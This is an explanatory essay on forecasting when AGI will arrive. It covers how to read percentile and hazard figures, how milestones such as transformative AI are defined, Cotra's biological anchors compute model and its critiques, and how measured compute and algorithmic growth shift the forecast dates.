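# When AGI will arrive: median and tail estimates, and how compute trends feed them

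## What an AGI forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters assign probabilities to a range of possible arrival dates. One such forecast is a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2040. Some people object to it because they expect AGI much sooner, and others because they expect it much later.

Forecasters arrive at these numbers in different ways. Some project when computing power will reach an amount they think is sufficient. Others extend measured trends in what AI systems can do, or poll experts. Each method produces a probability distribution over years. To tell how far two forecasters disagree, readers need to know which part of the distribution each is quoting and what event each is forecasting.

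### Reading the percentiles

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander takes AGI to mean AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is 2034, the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Half his probability lies between 2027 and 2045 and half lies outside that range, so his forecast is much less precise than "2034, give or take a couple of years", which is how people tend to interpret "median 2034".

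The tenth percentile is the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving, and the ninetieth is the year by which that chance reaches 90%. The span between them is the 80% interval. Alexander states neither percentile, but his tenth must fall before the end of 2027, because he gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by then. The early and late tails are the probabilities that AGI arrives well before or well after the median. A forecast with a late median can still have a substantial early tail. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), has a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, but gives it about a one in five chance of coming within five years.

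Cumulative percentages hide how the odds change from year to year. For that one needs the annual hazard: the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by the end of year t, the hazard in that year is

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)].

Taking Alexander's dates as ends of years, and holding the hazard constant within each stretch, gives roughly this:

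| Period | Probability added | Average per year | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2027 | 25 points | 17 points | 17% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25 points | 3.6 points | 5.6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25 points | 2.3 points | 6.1% |

Between the last two rows, the probability per year falls by about a third, but the hazard rises slightly. Half the forecast's probability is on AGI arriving by 2035, so the smaller yearly probability after that is a larger share of what remains.

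Alexander also describes a "modal scenario" in which AGI comes in 2031. The mode of a distribution is its most likely value, but his percentiles in the table put far more probability per year on the months before 2028 than on any later period, so 2031 cannot be the peak. The 25% may just be a round number. More likely, "modal scenario" means the story he finds most plausible when he tells it step by step, and the date in such a story need not be the most likely year.

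Ord's Forethought essay reproduces a full probability curve by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord splits the curve by American presidential terms, with 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. The hazard, or the chance of arrival in a term if such AI has not arrived before it, is 28% for the first term, 49% for the second (35 of the remaining 72) and 35% for the third (13 of the remaining 37). The hazard rises and then falls, as one would expect if Kokotajlo would take a long wait as evidence of an obstacle he had missed. He has since moved his forecast considerably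 earlier.

The mean, or probability-weighted average year, is a poor summary of these forecasts. Alexander's figures leave a quarter of the probability after 2045. His mean is about 2040 if that quarter averages 2060 and about 2062 if it averages 2150, but his median is 2034 in both cases. If a forecaster gives any chance to AGI never arriving, the forecast has no mean, because that outcome has no year to include in the average.

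### Why the late side is longer

Nearly every published distribution is skewed to the right, rising steeply to an early peak and then declining over decades. This is partly because AGI cannot arrive in the past. A forecast made in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2030 can be at most four years too late, but it can be any number of years too early.

Errors about pace have the same effect, because they multiply the time remaining. If the remaining work would take eight years at the expected speed, it would take four at double that speed and sixteen at half, so the same factor of error moves the date four years earlier or eight years later. Progress may well slow down. The December 2025 forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI comes to automate its own development, allows for growth in computing power and staff to slow as companies run into limits on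 chips, energy and investment. If the current boom does not produce AGI, the remaining progress may be slow.

The forecaster may also have misunderstood the problem. Eli Lifland, who helped build that model, moved its median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations. He also moved the ninetieth percentile from 2062 to 2085. His final range was therefore lopsided, with the tenth percentile at mid-2027, five years before the median, and the ninetieth more than fifty years after it. He too has shortened his forecast since, but the lopsidedness came from doubt about the model itself, which new data on AI progress only partly removes.

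Older forecasts have the same shape. The research institute Epoch AI tabulated ten of them in 2023, and seven had a median before 2100. In all seven, the gap from the median to the ninetieth percentile is more than twice the gap from the tenth percentile to the median. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because Epoch filled in missing values with a curve that is itself skewed toward later dates.

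Ord suspects that much public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Under his own distribution, people worried about catastrophe are right that the world could change within a few years, and more conservative people are right that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three.

### Dates for what?

The term "AGI" is vague enough that some people say it has already arrived. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that current frontier systems qualify. He uses a slightly stricter standard, but grants that this is debatable. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except as a vague label, and forecasts narrower milestones.

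*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the lowest of these milestones, the Automated Coder, which concerns only programming. The leading AI company, if it had this AI, would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the company's human researchers dispensable too. Top-expert-dominating AI is much broader, being at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alexander's AGI belongs somewhere between the Automated Coder and this level, since it must be broad but covers only 90% of knowledge-work jobs and need not match the best expert in each field.

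High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is an even harder threshold to meet. It requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including plumbing and surgery as well as desk work. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about HLMI in October 2023.

Transformative AI (TAI) has no fixed place on this ladder because it is defined by its effects. Convergence Analysis, a research group that surveyed forecasts in 2024, uses the term for AI that could change society at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A system could meet that description despite large gaps in its abilities. Ord defines TAI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

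The differences between these milestones amount to years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028, about two years before the 2030 median on his curve for top-expert ability. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, but they were less confident of the higher milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, giving it probabilities from 35% to 65% of arriving before 2028.

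Forecasts by different people are even harder to compare. Alexander's date for AGI is 2034 and Ord's is 2038. Alexander also expects a gap, with a median of four years, between his AGI and AI that clearly outstrips the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. If Ord's threshold is closer to that more capable AI, the two may hardly disagree. Even small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Convergence Analysis reports that the median was more than sixty years later when surveys asked about machines able to take over any *occupation* than when they asked about every *task*.

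### Capability and adoption

Almost all of these thresholds concern what an AI could do, not when employers would actually hand over the work. The surveys of AI researchers included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". An AI that could transform the economy might stay in a laboratory for some time without having that effect.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and AI has so far spread faster. An AGI could also do much of its own installation, including the work of the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire. Regulation is his main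 reason for expecting a longer gap. His median for the diffusion gap is longer than his median for reaching superhuman ability, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive while human-level AI is still spreading through workplaces.

A forecast that half of jobs will be automated by the 2040s is compatible with AGI in the early 2030s. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes a third date, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That might come before most people have noticed much difference in their work.

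### Forecasts with an "if"

Many forecasts also depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat the number. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be no such slowdowns. They settled on forecasting what happens if progress is as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

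Alexander notes in a footnote that his forecast assumes no catastrophe such as nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Elsewhere in the same post, he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI reaches the point of no return. If every such pause came before AGI and held past 2034, his unconditional chance of AGI by 2034 would be 0.6 × 50%, or 30%, instead of 50%. The true figure should lie between the two, since some pauses would come too late to matter and he thinks a pause is more likely if AGI is slow to arrive anyway. His unconditional median must therefore be later than 2034, but he does not say by how much.

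A different condition, "if AGI arrives before 2100", makes forecast dates earlier, sometimes much earlier. It excludes every case in which AGI comes later or never, so the conditional median is the year by which the original distribution reaches half of its probability for 2100. An extreme case in Epoch AI's table is the semi-informative priors model, which treats the history of AI research as a long series of failed trials. It estimates how likely the next trials are to succeed from that record and from the effort going into research. The table lists its probability of AGI as 10% by 2044 and 20% by 2100, so its unconditional median is some time after 2100, while its median conditional on arrival before 2100 is 2044.

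### The units of a compute forecast

Some forecasts start from the computing power used to train AI models, which is counted in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of internal numbers, and the model's training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Training compute grows when developers spend more money or when chips deliver more FLOP per dollar.

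Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a developer triples its spending, buys chips that do twice as much per dollar and adopts methods that need a quarter of the FLOP, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, a little over one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

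A compute forecast then compares this growing supply with a compute requirement, the amount of effective compute that the forecaster assumes would suffice for AGI. Dividing the gap between them, in orders of magnitude, by the orders of magnitude that supply gains each year gives the number of years until AGI. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore makes the date uncertain too. If the requirement is between three and nine orders of magnitude away and supply grows by one order a year, the possible dates span six years. If supply grows half as fast, they span twelve.

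The phrase "the same ability" is the weak point. Saying that a new method needs a quarter of the compute requires a measure on which the old and new systems score equally, and the answer can depend on the measure. The AI Futures Project now shows its results by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its forecasters still use effective compute underneath, but they call the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

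## Forecasting from compute: the biological anchors model

The rise of deep learning is one argument for forecasting AGI from computing power. Many of its methods were decades old by 2010 but became competitive only when researchers could run them on far larger computers. In a 2022 guide to the best-known compute forecast, Epoch AI put the growth in compute since 2010 at a factor of ten billion, compared with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. Researchers had also found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and its performance. If good ideas are plentiful and hardware is mostly what limits progress, the year in which hardware suffices is a fair guide to the year of AGI. Compute also has a unit of measurement, unlike research insight.

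### From running a brain to training one

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before deep learning worked. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up an estimate of the retina's processing to the whole brain and got about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used a figure of 10^16 and forecast human-level AI for 2029. Shane Legg extrapolated similar trends around the time he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and gave 2025 as the most likely year, with a mean of 2028. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s, but no program at the time came close to human intelligence.

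In deep learning, training produces the program, and it takes vastly more arithmetic than running the finished model for a second. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) therefore asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. By this she meant a single model that would amount to transformative AI if run in many copies, and she pictured one that would speed up economic growth tenfold. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that he found her forecast the most informative, though he considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness.

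Cotra could forecast the supply of compute from existing trends. She had no trend for the amount required, which she stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, because nobody had built a model with general intelligence. The only known example was the human brain, so she based her estimates on it. One could count the compute used to "train" a brain over a childhood or over the whole of evolution, or estimate what it would take to train an artificial network of about the brain's size. Cotra worked out six such estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

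### Six estimates of the requirement

Cotra took the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so a lifetime of learning comes to 10^24 FLOP. That is only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought a machine would need much more. AlphaStar had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of play, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on about 100 lifetimes of reading. She therefore raised the median by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP.

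Even that figure was suspicious, because companies could already have afforded such a training run and had good reason to try. She therefore gave no probability to values below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any one time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm, which she put at 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying the three gives 10^41 FLOP. She thought this was very likely more than enough, since AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less compute than this estimate assigns to one second of evolution, which is far too little time for evolution to produce such a skill. There was also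 no selection pressure to keep population sizes small. Cotra gave a 90% probability that this amount or less would be enough.

Between these extremes she used a formula for training a network:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person would in a second, which for a language model is three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of separate pieces of experience that a model with P parameters needs, where α is about 0.8 according to the scaling laws of the time.

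Cotra's example was a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as people do. She assumed it would need a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's, with F at 10^11, three billion parameters, and H at 3,600 seconds (one hour). With K at 1,700, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 hour-long lessons, which take roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, that would cost about $200 million. Nobody had spent that much on such a model by 2020, so its absence was no sign of a basic flaw in deep learning.

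For a transformative model she set F at 10^16, ten times the brain's figure, to allow for human designs being less efficient than evolved ones. A typical network using that much compute would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She could not settle on a value for H, so she built three anchors, with short, medium and long horizons.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. If researchers could do likewise, P would fall to 7.5 × 10^8, though H would be long, between one and 32 years. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, so Cotra reasoned that if genome size determined the cost of training, someone could have trained the video-game learner for less than $3 million. Nobody had, despite various attempts,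 and she counted that as substantial evidence against the anchor.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
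| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these suffices | | Above all of the above | 10% |

Cotra acknowledged that the weights are judgements. She put 35% on anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon network and 35% on those that require more, so her overall median lies close to that anchor, near 10^35 FLOP. Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the results barely change if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The other anchors mostly widen the distribution. The full distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, another early critique.

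### The horizon length

Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts with the inefficiency of the training algorithm. A model that had to learn new jobs or sciences as quickly as a person would need a more efficient way to learn. Researchers had not dramatically improved the algorithm's efficiency in decades of use, so the better method would probably have to emerge inside the model, as it did inside animals. Natural selection took whole generations to act on differences in how well animals learned. If training has to select for learning ability in the same way, each training example would span months or years.

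She also listed ways around this. People can reward a model immediately for steps that are likely to pay off later, as adults praise children for doing homework. A model might learn short pieces of reasoning and combine them, or skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. Or the long-range behaviour might be simple enough to learn from a few long training examples.

A small disagreement here can change the answer enormously. Suppose that a fraction q of training goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and more than four years if q is 0.2. In 2020, nobody had a measurement that could distinguish between these cases.

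People easily confuse H, which describes training, with what is now called a time horizon, the length of task that a finished system can complete. Alexander seems to confuse the two when he rules out the seconds-long anchor because AI systems already manage tasks that take people hours. If a model learned mainly from second-by-second feedback and could then work for hours, that would support the short-horizon anchor, because it would show that learning from short-term feedback can carry over to long tasks. The evidence from current systems is not conclusive either way, since developers also train them directly on long tasks.

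### What developers could afford

On the supply side, Cotra forecast spending, price and algorithms separately. She expected developers to scale up quickly to a training run costing about $1 billion in 2025, and then double their spending every two years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* describes a ceiling on this growth at 1% of the largest economy's output, after which spending can only grow with the economy, at about 3% a year. The ceiling came from precedents such as the Manhattan Project. Cotra expected the price of a FLOP to halve every two and a half years and to stop falling after a millionfold improvement.

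Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one measurement. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because she thought researchers make faster progress on a fixed benchmark, which they can optimise directly, than they would on a transformative model that did not yet exist. She also capped the total gain from better algorithms at a different level for each anchor. She said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and her estimate proved far too slow.

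### Where supply meets the requirement

GPT-3 had used roughly 10^23 FLOP, and a requirement of 10^35 is twelve orders of magnitude away. Alexander gives 3.6 times a year as the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected. The wait is then

12 / log10(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 21.6 years,

which leads to about 2042. The full model's median is ten years later.

Most of that difference comes from growth slowing down. Cotra's inputs allow a very fast start, because raising spending from AlphaStar's roughly $1 million to $1 billion in 2025 adds three orders of magnitude. Cheaper chips and better algorithms add another 1.2, if algorithms also double in efficiency every two and a half years. From 2025, the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, until spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042 and growth drops to 1.8 times a year. By this rough estimate, effective compute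 grows by almost eleven orders of magnitude by 2042 and reaches the full twelve in 2046 or 2047. The estimate leaves out the caps on algorithmic progress, which would push the date later.

The same reckoning gives a crossing date for each anchor. Supply passes the lifetime median in about 2027, the short-horizon median in 2035, the genome's in 2041, the medium-horizon median in 2044, the long-horizon median in 2058 and evolution's in 2070. To turn these into a probability for a given year, Cotra took the chance under each anchor that the compute affordable in that year would suffice, multiplied it by the anchor's weight and added up the results:

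P(t) = Σ wᵢ Gᵢ(C(t))

C(t) is the effective compute that a developer can afford in year t, wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, and Gᵢ is the probability under that anchor that C(t) is enough. By 2035, for example, C(t) has reached the median of the short-horizon distribution, so the total includes half of that anchor's 20% weight, most of the lifetime anchor's 5%, and small shares of the others. The sum is perhaps 15 to 20%. Cotra's own estimate was about 15% by 2036.

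The spread in the estimated compute requirement has little effect on the median. Epoch AI reports an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with the tenth percentile in 2031. The cumulative probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about 0.6 a year in the second half of the century. The ninetieth percentile falls after 2100, partly because Cotra assumed that if even the evolution anchor was too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

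Sources give Cotra's median as 2050, 2052 or 2053. Epoch AI gives 2052 and explains that she rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Alexander's original review, *Biological Anchors*, also gives 2052, and his later retrospective gives 2053. The difference is unimportant because the tenth percentile and the median are 21 years apart.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the model's 2020 figures had been close to her overall view at the time, because no other way of thinking about the question had moved her far from them. She then shortened them considerably.

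| By | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | | 50% |
| 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

Cotra now required less of an AI before counting it as transformative. One that could automate much of AI research seemed to her enough to bring about the wider economic transformation, and such a system needs fewer abilities than one that transforms the economy unaided. She had also come to think that short-horizon training might be sufficient, which shifts probability from training requirements of 10^34 or 10^38 FLOP towards 10^31. AI had also advanced faster than she expected. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later counted about five changes in the update, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the input that was furthest off.

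The new median is 2040, the same as in the forecast that opened this discussion, but the chance by 2035 is now far more than 10%. If transformative AI has not come by 2036, her numbers imply a 23% chance that it will come in the next four years, or about 6% a year. If it has not come by 2040 either, the chance drops to about 2% a year. One reader, commenting under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, thought this drop too abrupt, because nobody can know so precisely when growth in compute will level off. Some drop does follow from the theory, because if compute sets the date, the yearly chance is high while developers are increasing their spending quickly and lower once they cannot.

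Cotra also gave reasons to expect later dates, including regulation and the size of the investment required. Another reader pointed out that regulation is a particular problem for this kind of forecast. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so the more progress depends on compute, the more easily governments can slow it. Like Alexander's forecast, Cotra's 2020 model left out such interventions.

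### Yudkowsky: biology does not fix the requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers are different kinds of machine, so you can't infer how many operations one needs from how many the other uses. The amount needed depends on the algorithm. The right one might need very little compute, and the methods of 2020 might fail with any amount. He also expected new methods that nobody could sensibly describe as old methods using a few times less compute.

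One of his challenges, which appears in *Bio Anchors*, a collection of passages from Alexander's review, shows what he meant. If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, they become 16 times as efficient in a decade. Somebody with the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much compute. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers. It is hard to believe that this much extra compute would have made up for what they had yet to learn.

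This is a strong objection to treating algorithmic progress as a steady discount. Cotra allowed separately for breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, but she had no way to measure them. Her estimate of the compute required also depended on scaling laws that soon changed. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had it growing with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. One reader of her update took this to mean that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had allowed. Another concluded that, given enough data, a model much smaller than the brain might be sufficient.

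Karnofsky replied that critics had mistaken the purpose of the exercise. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that people had pointed out and still found the method useful. Training one enormous model by brute force is a wasteful way to build AI. If it would probably work by a certain date, then AI should probably arrive by then, and a more efficient method would only bring the date forward.

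Treating the anchors as an upper limit on the date is a reasonable defence, but it concedes a good deal, because Cotra had used her estimate as roughly a median. Yudkowsky's main practical conclusion was that AI would come sooner than the 2050s, either because deep learning would get there quickly or because, if it was going to take thirty years, somebody would find a better method first. An upper limit is consistent with that conclusion.

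Events so far support Yudkowsky on the date and Cotra on the mechanism. Alexander finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has displaced deep learning. More compute and steadily better algorithms have produced most of the progress since 2020, and the scaling laws have mostly held. The closest thing to a new paradigm came in 2024, when developers began letting models use much more compute to think before answering. Cotra's model had no term for this change, which extended deep learning rather than replacing it. But Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates did not need a new paradigm, and few people now expect AGI as late as the 2050s unless they also expect deep learning to stall.

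Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps Cotra's supply calculation but derives the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. As a language model grows, its text becomes harder to tell apart from human writing, and the scaling laws predict how long a passage a judge would need to see before noticing the difference. Once that passage is as long as a scientific paper, the model should be able to write one. This too is an upper limit on the compute required, since an AI could do the work well without sounding human. The approach addresses the complaint about brains and worms, but someone must still choose which task, at what length, would count as transformative.

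### Nostalgebraist: the result rests on hardware trends

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticized the model's forecast of how much compute would be available. In his view, the model rested on essentially one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper at the rate associated with Moore's law. Given decades of exponential growth, developers would eventually have enough compute for anything, even for rerunning the evolution of animal brains. The anchors would then affect the forecast much less than Cotra's careful treatment of them suggests. She had spent most of her time estimating how much compute was needed and comparatively little on the trends that would make it available.

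Alexander never quite accepted this. He replied that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that a model that assumes continued hardware progress still has to calculate when there will be enough compute. His logic is fair, but continued hardware progress is a less secure assumption than the absence of a meteor, and it affects the forecast much more.

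Superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-range questions, took part in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament. They expected the price of compute to halve about every four years and spending on the largest training runs to double only about every eight. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put those expectations into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of how much compute transformative AI would require. The slower growth in compute supply alone moved the median forecast forty years later, to around 2090.

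Changing the requirement has a smaller effect. At the growth rates Cotra expected, making it ten times larger delays the forecast by between two and a half and four years, so even the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians add only a little over two decades. Her forecasts of spending and prices have held up much better than the superforecasters' inputs, and on Alexander's account it now looks as if AGI will come before Moore's law ends. In that respect nostalgebraist picked the wrong parameter. But he also mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress, which turned out to contain the largest error, rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

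## Rerunning the compute model with measured growth

We now have six years of data on the quantities Cotra had to guess in 2020. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the main successor to Cotra's, with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison in Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Physical compute in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and better algorithms made each FLOP three times as productive each year.

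With the measured rate, the wait in the twelve-order example becomes

12 / log10(10.7) = 12 / 1.029 ≈ 11.7 years,

and the crossing date moves from 2042 to about 2032. The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, but the coincidence is informative. Hardware and spending alone grew as fast as the earlier models had expected everything together to grow. If algorithms had not improved at all since 2020, the example would still give 2042.

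### The inputs one by one

| Yearly growth in | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 4x until 2025, then 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.5x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | barely above 1x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Length of the run | no change | no change | some growth |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.3x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 2.5x | 10.7x to 12x |

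Alexander gives 3.6x for both of the earlier models, while Crox gets 2.5x from Davidson's default settings. Their figures for actual growth also differ slightly. Crox estimates that physical compute grew 4x to 5x a year, which brings the total to about 12x. Epoch AI measured physical compute across its database of notable models and found growth of 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Using 12x shortens the wait in the example by only about half a year, so the choice of figure hardly matters here.

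Neither of the earlier models allowed for longer training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used for frontier runs grew by only about 2.4x a year, and developers also ran it for longer. Epoch considers runs of more than a year unlikely, so this source of compute growth is temporary.

The latest spending figures show no sharp slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a data collection updated in November 2026, reports that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. This spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the largest training run.

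Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Expected growth was 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and measured growth was 1.03, a difference of 0.47. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x a year accounts for 0.36 of that, or about three quarters. Correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would have moved the example's date from 2042 to 2033, while correcting physical compute alone would have moved it only to 2038.

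### Why the algorithmic estimate was low

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured on six image classifiers, the newest from 2019. Hernandez and Brown also cited a similar trend in optimisation software, where the time to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, of six fields of computing, but it mostly predated deep learning and she did not examine it in detail. According to a colleague's summary, its halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

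She then lengthened these times, because a fixed benchmark is easier to optimise than a model nobody has built. She also thought a transformative model might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

The adjustment explains only about a third of Cotra's error on algorithms. A halving time of 16 months is a gain of about 1.7x a year, so even the unadjusted figure from her source was far below 3x. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold between tasks. By the end of the study, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had found most of the savings, while frontier models still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had considered the difference between a benchmark and the frontier, but she expected progress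 to be slower at the frontier.

### Davidson's model: when AI does some of the research

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the requirement for AGI much as Cotra did, but he also modelled what happens when AI starts to do some of the work of improving AI. The report assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods rather than from a new paradigm. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to use AI for a task and could make the necessary changes within a year.

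Davidson's central estimate of the requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He assumed that AI could do the easiest 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with 10,000 times less compute. Between these two points, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute, so a model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor automates more tasks, including some in chip and AI software development.

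A simplified calculation shows how this speeds up research. Suppose every task is necessary and AI does a fraction f of them at almost no cost. Human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining 1 − f, and research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Research is 1.25 times as fast at 20% automation, twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%, so most of the acceleration comes as the last tasks are automated. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

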